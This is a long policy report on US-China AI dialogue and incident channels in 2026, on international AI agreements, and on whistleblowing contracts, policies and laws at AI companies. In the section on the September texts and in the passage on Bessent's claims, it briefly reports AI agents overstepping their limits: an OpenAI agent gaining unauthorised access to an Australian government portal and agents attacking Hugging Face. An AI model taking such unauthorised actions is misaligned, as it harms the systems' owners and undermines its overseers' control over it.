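American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It went badly, partly because the two delegations had different expertise. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the American team consisted of technical experts and the Chinese team of political and foreign policy officials. The governments also wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Beijing as treating them much like earlier climate talks, as a way to stabilise the overall relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

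Six months later in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president, and the Asia Society blames this mainly on how they were staffed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the talks' results as "modest".

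In May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the United States and China would hold a new dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The consultant Paul Triolo predicted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that officials would at most settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

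### The two texts of September 2026

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Chinese officials the weekend before, and the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Late on 25 September, the White House published the results of the visit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published Beijing's list the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

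| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for SI incidents | The two countries agree to establish one for AI incidents |
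| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two names differ less in meaning than they appear to, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The American text therefore doesn't restrict the dialogue to future systems. Beijing has not confirmed that Xi agreed to adopt the term. Its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

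A more important gap is that neither text defines an incident. The texts also set no deadline for a warning. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what the two sides would tell each other.

A recent case shows why these details matter. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing might have suspected American intelligence. Preventing that misunderstanding would have required OpenAI to notice what its agent had done and tell Washington, officials there to decide that it was serious enough to report to Beijing, and Beijing to believe them.

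The first step is unreliable in the United States because no federal law specifically requires AI developers to report such incidents. California's reports go to a state office, and even the 72-hour deadline in the FRONTIER Act could be too slow during a cyberattack. Governments can share only what they know, so an international channel depends on domestic reporting laws that Congress has yet to pass.

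### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, and he repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this included a commitment to slow AI development.

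Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's official account (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

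The most specific result came out a day later, in a television interview. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. The White House did not respond when The Epoch Times asked about it, Frudd (2026) wrote in that outlet's article *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

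Bessent described the agreement in two ways that mean different things, so his oral account is a poor substitute for a written text. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A warship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second. "Involved" is also vague, because it could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that an officer switched the system on.

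TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be hard even with a precise text, because an observer of a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision. Both militaries also have reasons to automate more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. In September, the United States announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two Senate bills to preserve human responsibility in the American armed forces have not passed.

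The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was as impossible to verify as the Shenzhen understanding, but it was narrower and the White House published it. It also required little of either side, since no nuclear power is known to want a machine to decide on a launch. The Shenzhen understanding would require much more if the governments wrote it down in its broader form.

At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had still been reluctant to add any. He did not say what the joint guardrails would contain or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Frudd reported that Trump also told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

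### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government is known to have announced a November session of the AI dialogue or the opening of the alert channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development. No report has named the offices at either end or described a test message.

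Despite the silence, officials may have met in private. The governments could also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. But they publicised similar work on trade. The two countries set up a Board of Trade in the same series of summits, and China's commerce ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The governments could easily have announced an AI session that met its deadline as a success, so it seems more likely that none took place in the form the September texts suggest. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

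### Summits, the Council of Europe and the United Nations

Agreements among larger groups of countries are older but impose even fewer obligations concerning frontier AI. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They committed to cooperate on understanding the risks but set no limits.

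At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies rather than states made the promise that comes closest to a limit. Sixteen developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, agreed to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below those levels. The promise is voluntary, and each company sets its own levels and judges its own compliance.

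After Seoul, the summits focused more on economic opportunity. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries, including China and this time the United States, endorsed a declaration that favoured secure and trustworthy AI and wider access to it. The declaration did not oblige any of them to change their policies.

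The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the only binding international treaty devoted to AI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. A state becomes a party only by ratifying it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. The United States signed in 2024, but China has not.

Parties to the convention must make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They may choose how to address the same risks from private companies. The convention does not cover national defence, lets parties exempt their national security work, and leaves out most research and development. It relies on parties reporting regularly to one another and on remedies in national law. A state that ratifies it could therefore still train a model of any size.

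The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI in a yearly report without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested groups, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It can produce a summary of the discussion but cannot make rules. The mandate of both bodies excludes military AI.

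The Security Council is the one UN body that can bind every member state. Altman and Amodei briefed it on the dangers of AI on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. The briefing created no obligations, and the United States and China could each veto a binding resolution.

| Process | Who has accepted it | Obligation | Evidence of compliance | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments | To exchange views and set up a line for incidents | None agreed | None |
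| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Two presidents, by Bessent's account | To keep humans involved in military decisions | None agreed | None |
| Summit declarations | Between 28 and more than 80 countries | General principles | None agreed | None |
| Seoul company commitments | 16 companies at first | To stop if risks exceed levels the company sets | The company's own reports | Public criticism |
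| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | To protect rights where public authorities use AI | Reports to the other parties | National courts and regulators |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | UN members | None on developers | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Invented reports that governments have signed a global treaty limiting AI circulate online. A real treaty has a published text, a list of signatories and rules on when it takes effect. For example, the Council of Europe's convention is number 225 in its treaty series, where anyone can check which states have ratified it. No comparable record exists for a treaty that limits frontier AI. Official texts are also the better guide to real agreements, and it helps to read both sides' versions, as the two September lists show.

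### Why Washington holds back

The American government opposes both slowing AI down and international rules as such. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He calls for care and signed a voluntary accord with American companies in September, but he wants any controls to remain American. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, welcomed the dialogue with China on condition that it did not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

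This reflects a belief that the country that leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said after Shenzhen. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) shows that the official in charge of the dialogue agrees with him. A government that believes this has a strong motive to cheat on any limit, and the September texts include no way to detect cheating and no penalties for it.

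Bessent told CNBC that cooperation on military AI and competition for the lead were "two very different" matters. That is partly right, since two rivals can agree not to let software start a war while each tries to build better software. But an agreement on the pace of development would be about the competition itself, so cooperation and competition could not be treated separately.

He also argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, and claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. The second claim is false, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and the Australian portal case also involved an American system. A longer American lead does not protect against danger from American systems.

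### Why Beijing holds back

Chinese leaders speak more warmly about international cooperation. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai and supports a central role for the UN. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026).

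None of this amounts to accepting a limit. A Chinese speech published by Fudan University quotes Xi's demand that AI remain under human control at all times, but compares development and security to the two wings of a bird. It also sets out a plan to reach a new stage of an "intelligent economy" by 2035. In this view, safety measures should accompany growth and help sustain it, which leaves little room for a pause.

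Each government also suspected that calls for a slowdown served the other. After Amodei's September essay, Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. Amodei's support for the export controls had given the Chinese side some grounds for this suspicion. Both governments softened their language before the summit, but neither endorsed a slowdown.

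The design of a limit would matter as much as the agreement to have one. If the two countries froze their stocks of chips, the United States would keep its advantage in computing power. An equal cap on the size of training runs would remove much of that advantage. Each side therefore has a reason to prefer the design that the other is least likely to accept.

### Chip controls and cooperation

Export controls make this suspicion harder to overcome. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its new rule on Chinese access to chips abroad, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. An American official could reasonably defend the rule on security grounds, but its timing gave Beijing an example of Washington restricting Chinese AI while asking for China's help with AI's risks.

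The American position is also hard to predict. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling chips to China and that Bessent is more hawkish. Trump has said he wants to sell only older chips and would accept selling none, though he noted that China would then make its own. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, is therefore offering Chinese negotiators cooperation on safety while also wanting tighter controls on their hardware.

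Brookings says the two sides need to settle, among other questions, how the dialogue relates to the chip controls. Keeping them separate would protect the safety talks from new export disputes, but it would also limit what the talks could achieve, because any serious agreement would have to cover compute. Separation makes sense for an incident channel, since a warning about a runaway AI system is useful to both countries whatever chips they sell each other.

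### Whether modest agreements lead to stronger ones

Supporters of the dialogue see it as a first step. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular talks before an emergency. Researchers at CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warn that governments could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. Shared testing practice could also support a treaty that restricts dangerous models, because such a treaty needs tests that both sides accept, and their experts cannot develop these without comparing methods.

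Cold War history gives some support to the idea that one agreement can lead to another. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and the crisis probably made both agreements possible, so the sequence is weak evidence that the first led to the second. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a better model for AI. It set rules for how American and Soviet ships should behave near each other and established yearly meetings to review what had gone wrong, which gave the talks a definite subject.

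The United States and China have a less encouraging record of keeping communication channels open. China suspended several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In both cases, China refused contact in protest when it was most needed, and it could do the same with an AI channel.

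The evidence on AI itself comes from one short episode. The Geneva talks took place six months before the Lima statement and may have helped to produce it, but they ended with the Biden administration. Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes exercises in which participants worked through scenarios involving non-state attackers and inconsistent AI behaviour, and used the Lima consensus to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. Such meetings can give officials ideas and a common vocabulary, but the participants cannot commit their governments.

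There is reasonable evidence that talks can produce narrow statements and keep experts in contact, and very little evidence that they lead to limits with inspections. The dialogue can still be worthwhile, because a working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even without a treaty, and it costs almost nothing. But campaigners who want a slowdown shouldn't treat the September agreement as the start of one until it has produced something harder to reverse.

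The governments could make the channel more credible without giving up any advantage in AI. They could publish a definition of an incident, name the offices responsible, and staff them with career officials who would stay after an election. They could also test the line regularly so that they would discover any failure before a crisis. American and Soviet operators sent test messages over their hotline every hour.

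## Contracts and reporting channels inside AI companies

An AI company's employees will often be the first to know of a serious AI incident, and they may have signed contracts that make speaking out very expensive. Companies also offer internal channels for raising concerns, but employees have to decide whether they can trust these channels.

### How a contract can silence a worker

A company can keep its workers quiet through contracts, without threatening them. When they join, most employees sign confidentiality terms that forbid them to reveal the company's private information. These terms don't stop a former employee from calling the company reckless, but they may prevent them from giving any evidence. A non-disparagement agreement forbids the criticism itself, even if it is true and reveals no secrets.

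Equity makes it expensive to break either promise. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or similar units that vest, meaning employees earn them in instalments. Workers who leave normally give up their unvested units and keep the rest. If the company can also cancel vested units, a worker who criticises it risks losing pay already earned.

A redacted exit letter and release from OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees 60 days to sign the release if they wanted to keep their vested equity units. Those who signed promised not to make disparaging statements to any third party in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. They also had to keep the terms secret from everyone except their lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family, and they were liable if one of these people talked. If they broke the agreement,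 OpenAI could take back the units and recover its legal costs. Most disputes would go to private arbitration, so the public might never hear of them.

The release allowed people to give information to government agencies and to exercise rights that no contract can remove. But a worker who read it without a lawyer might not have known how far those exceptions went, and a mistake could have cost millions of dollars.

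### Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024. On 11 May, in a comment on LessWrong, he confirmed that he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin that supports insiders at AI companies, describes what followed. Kokotajlo said the equity he was giving up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. On those figures, the family would have had $300,000 to $350,000 left.

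Refusing to sign left him free to criticise OpenAI, but not as free as he wanted. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still barred him from revealing the company's private information.

On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper published a Vox investigation of the exit agreements. In a summary quoted by Willison, she wrote that the agreements banned criticism for life and that even acknowledging them was a violation. This helps to explain why outsiders had not heard of a practice that apparently went back to 2017. People who had signed could not mention it, so the disclosure had to come from someone who had refused to sign.

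OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication. The next day, Altman said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provisions. Not having used the clause is also a weak defence, because a company doesn't need to enforce a term that everyone obeys.

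OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. More than 500 people may have signed such agreements, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

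Individual companies made these decisions, and another AI company could still write the same terms into its contracts unless a law prevents it. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to act on the agreements, alleging that OpenAI had broken federal law by discouraging staff from warning regulators. The release permitted such warnings but made signatories waive any money from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf. That waiver may have covered the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips.

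The complaint has had no known result. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that month, but neither the SEC nor OpenAI has announced a penalty, a settlement or the end of an investigation. The SEC usually keeps investigations confidential, so its silence doesn't show that it rejected the complaint. OpenAI had already dropped the non-disparagement clause in May, so press coverage, not the regulator, produced the main change.

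### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while there is no effective government oversight. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated.

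They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
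4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious, but the signatories limited it by accepting that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process where one exists. The letter leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate. A company could call its new hotline adequate, while an employee might disagree and go to the press.

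Eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Five still worked at one of the two companies: four at OpenAI, who all signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, who gave his name. Nanda still leads a research team at DeepMind, and two of the former OpenAI employees now work at Anthropic, so signing did not necessarily end a career in the industry. But these researchers had strong reputations, and a contractor or junior engineer might have done worse.

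OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important. A spokesperson pointed to an anonymous hotline, open since April, and a new Safety and Security Committee. The Decoder noted that Altman was a member of the committee. OpenAI did not commit to the four principles in its reply. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

### How an internal channel works

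OpenAI's current reporting policy, dated 12 January 2026, divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns (OpenAI, 2026). An employee can report misconduct to a manager, the personnel or legal department, the compliance team, or the anonymous Integrity Line hotline. The company aims to confirm receipt within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and takes the findings to the appropriate manager to agree on an outcome. The employee should receive an update within 30 days. In cases such as alleged retaliation, OpenAI may check on the employee again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

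OpenAI handles safety concerns through a review that it says is not a formal investigation. It encourages staff to raise concerns in ordinary discussions first, but they can go to the compliance team or the hotline at any time. Compliance staff, with help from experts, then check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. They can pass the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee.

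An employee who reports that a colleague intentionally broke a safety policy is reporting misconduct, and the company assigns an investigator if the report is credible. If the same employee reports that an approved model is dangerous, the review may end once the compliance team finds that the right executives approved the model. That is reasonable for a difference of judgement, but it does little to help an employee who thinks those executives are the problem.

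The hotline lets compliance staff ask an anonymous reporter further questions, and OpenAI says it cannot use technical data to identify the person. But a manager could still guess who made the report if, for example, only four people knew about a failed test.

Workers also have reason to be cautious about reporting internally first. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC figures showing that 75 percent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first raised the matter inside their organisation, as had 95 percent of people in documented retaliation cases. The two figures come from different groups, so they give only a rough indication of the risk, but if they described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. Part of the explanation is that an employer cannot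 retaliate against a whistleblower it doesn't know about.

### The published policies

AIWI launched a campaign on 30 July 2025 to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time, only OpenAI had done so, according to WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblower organisations that supports the campaign. The Information reported that one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

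Anthropic published a reporting policy that December, but it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on the safeguards that more capable models require. Employees can report anonymously through an outside provider's system. Reports go to the officer responsible for the scaling policy, at that time the co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. An employee with a complaint about the chief executive might well have wanted to report to someone else, because the president, Daniela Amodei, was his sister. Anthropic can also rewrite the scaling policy, and the channel does not cover a dangerous decision that complies with the current version.

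| Company | What it had published by January 2026 | Who receives a safety report | Score for protecting safety reports from secrecy agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Compliance team, which may pass it to leaders or a board committee | 7 out of 10 |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its scaling rules | The officer responsible for those rules, or the president | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | Channels listed in the code | 7 (for Google) |
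| xAI | No policy | Not public | 0 |
| Meta | No full policy | Not public | 0 |

The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, as AIWI reported them. Anthropic got full marks because it had explicitly stated that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent reports about safety. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero, as did xAI and Meta. A zero means that a company has disclosed no such protection, so its staff may have undisclosed rights.

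The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own and did not explain why. Google's code forbids retaliation and also covers its extended workforce. According to the Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), xAI said it had a policy that applied only to its own employees, so contractors who saw something dangerous there could not rely on it.

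AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most detailed outside assessment. AIWI and a group of legal scholars and practitioners had made 13 recommendations on the old three-page policy, and found that the new version at least partly addressed eight. OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received the recommendations. The main improvements were the deadlines, the separate category for safety concerns and a larger role for the compliance team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the earlier version for sending reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute.

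In OpenAI's reporting system, AIWI found no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, no right of appeal and no way for employees to go straight to the board's safety committee. The company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding beyond existing law, because most American technology workers have contracts that let their employer dismiss them at any time. OpenAI publishes no figures on how many people use the system or what happens to them afterwards.

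OpenAI has largely met the first principle of the 2024 letter by dropping its ban on criticism. It has met part of the second, since staff can report anonymously and may go to regulators without telling the company, but it offers no independent organisation to receive reports. It has not accepted the fourth. Its policy lists leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct, with no general exception for when other channels have failed.

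A good policy can still fail in practice. AIWI wants companies to publish the number of whistleblowing reports they receive, the outcomes, and the share of whistleblowers who later leave. None of the six companies it tracks had done this. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a study of about 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published whistleblowing statistics. AI companies could presumably do the same without revealing anything about their models. AIWI also says that many AI insiders don't know or trust their employer's system, though it gives no figures.

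### A disputed dismissal and a public resignation

In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, and had told colleagues she doubted the company could keep it from teenagers. According to the newspaper, OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

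Public evidence doesn't show which account is right. An employee who objects to a product can still be dismissed for unrelated misconduct, but a company can also use an accusation of misconduct to remove a critic. An investigator would need to know when the complaint against her arose, who decided on it and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints. The company holds most of those records. Nolan drew a similar conclusion in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (October 2026), writing that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

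Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 involved no such dispute. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he announced his resignation in a series of public posts. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He suggested preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. He thought competition made compromises on safety inevitable. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according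 to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Coxon gave a public warning but accused nobody of breaking a particular rule, so an investigator would have had nothing definite to check. A report of misconduct would have to include details such as what happened, when, and which rule or promise was broken. A regulator or treaty inspector can do far more with such a report than with a public warning. A warning can still change opinion, and Coxon's carried weight because he had helped to build the systems he fears.

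General warnings and specific reports also need different protection. Non-disparagement agreements are the main obstacle to a general warning like Coxon's, while a specific report usually requires an exception to confidentiality. Kokotajlo made both kinds of statement. When he resigned in April 2024, he warned in general terms that OpenAI was neglecting safety. In a comment in May, he revealed a particular contract that a journalist could obtain and check, and OpenAI changed its terms within days.

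### Trade secrets, security and false alarms

The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. A training method can be very valuable to a rival, and disclosure can't be undone. This is a good argument for confidentiality terms, but it does not justify a ban on criticism that applies even when the critic reveals nothing secret.

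The security objection is stronger, because a thief could claim to be collecting evidence. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The charge is unproven, but companies do need to stop people from copying secrets. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid most of the danger, since an employee can say that a test failed and where the results are without taking any files. The regulator would need secure systems, or it would become another target for thieves.

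Employees can also be wrong. An engineer may see a dangerous flaw without knowing that another team has already fixed it, and experts often disagree about whether a model is safe enough. If the engineer goes to the press, a mistake can damage the company and make the public less willing to believe the next warning. A mistaken report to a regulator only takes up some staff time, provided the regulator employs people who can understand the evidence.

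An independent adviser could catch some mistakes earlier. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. The service could help an insider who wonders whether a test result is normal. But the adviser hears only the insider's account and cannot inspect the system. A question detailed enough to get a useful answer may also reveal a secret or identify the person asking.

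Companies may also fear that their staff will become less candid. If any message could reach a regulator, researchers might stop writing down their doubts, and the company would lose early warnings of problems. But fear of the employer can also make staff less candid. One insider told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal, and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. A confidential channel to a small expert body would probably harm candour less than leaks to the press, because internal debates would stay private.

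Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could become a reporting channel because a worker could show them evidence without taking it out of the building. The worker would first need to know whether the evaluators' contracts allowed them to tell a regulator what they had seen.

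## Laws that protect AI whistleblowers

A company can change its own reporting policy at any time, and courts may not enforce it for a worker who relied on it. A whistleblower law gives workers a right that their employer cannot withdraw. But the laws that apply to AI companies differ widely, and a worker may lose their job in California for a warning that would be safe to give in New York.

### The parts of a whistleblower law

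Whistleblower laws forbid employers from retaliating against workers, such as by dismissing them, demoting them or taking away their equity, but only for some reports. A report is a protected disclosure if the law covers the person who makes it, its subject and its recipient. If any of these conditions isn't met, the worker can lose a retaliation case, however serious the danger they reported.

Most of these laws protect a worker whose report turns out to be wrong, as long as the worker had a reasonable belief in it. This means that the worker honestly believed the report and that someone with similar training and information could have believed it too. This standard suits AI, where experts often disagree about the same test result. An engineer who reports a dangerous flaw could keep the protection even if later tests showed that the model was harmless.

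The burden of proof often decides whistleblower cases, because few employers write down that they are punishing someone for speaking up. Congress created a two-step rule for airline workers in 2000 and later applied it to employees of listed companies. The worker must first show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, meaning it played some part. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the worker doesn't have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

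According to Capitol Releases, some federal employees who report problems as part of their normal duties have faced a harder test, "actual retaliation", which Senator Chuck Grassley wants to abolish. A similar test would be a serious obstacle for AI safety staff, because finding dangers is their job.

Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation. Under the two-step rule, she would only have to show that her objections contributed to it, and the short time between her objections and the dismissal might help. OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint even if she had not objected. But she could use this rule only if a law covered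 her objections, which concerned a planned product rather than a crime.

A worker who wins a retaliation case can usually get their job back, along with lost pay and legal costs. These remedies arrive late, sometimes years later, and few people want to return to a team they reported. For many workers, the main benefit of these laws is probably that they lead the employer's lawyers to advise against retaliating.

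### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. An AI model can be dangerous but legal, because few laws limit what a model may be able to do. The open letter "A Right to Warn" made this complaint in 2024.

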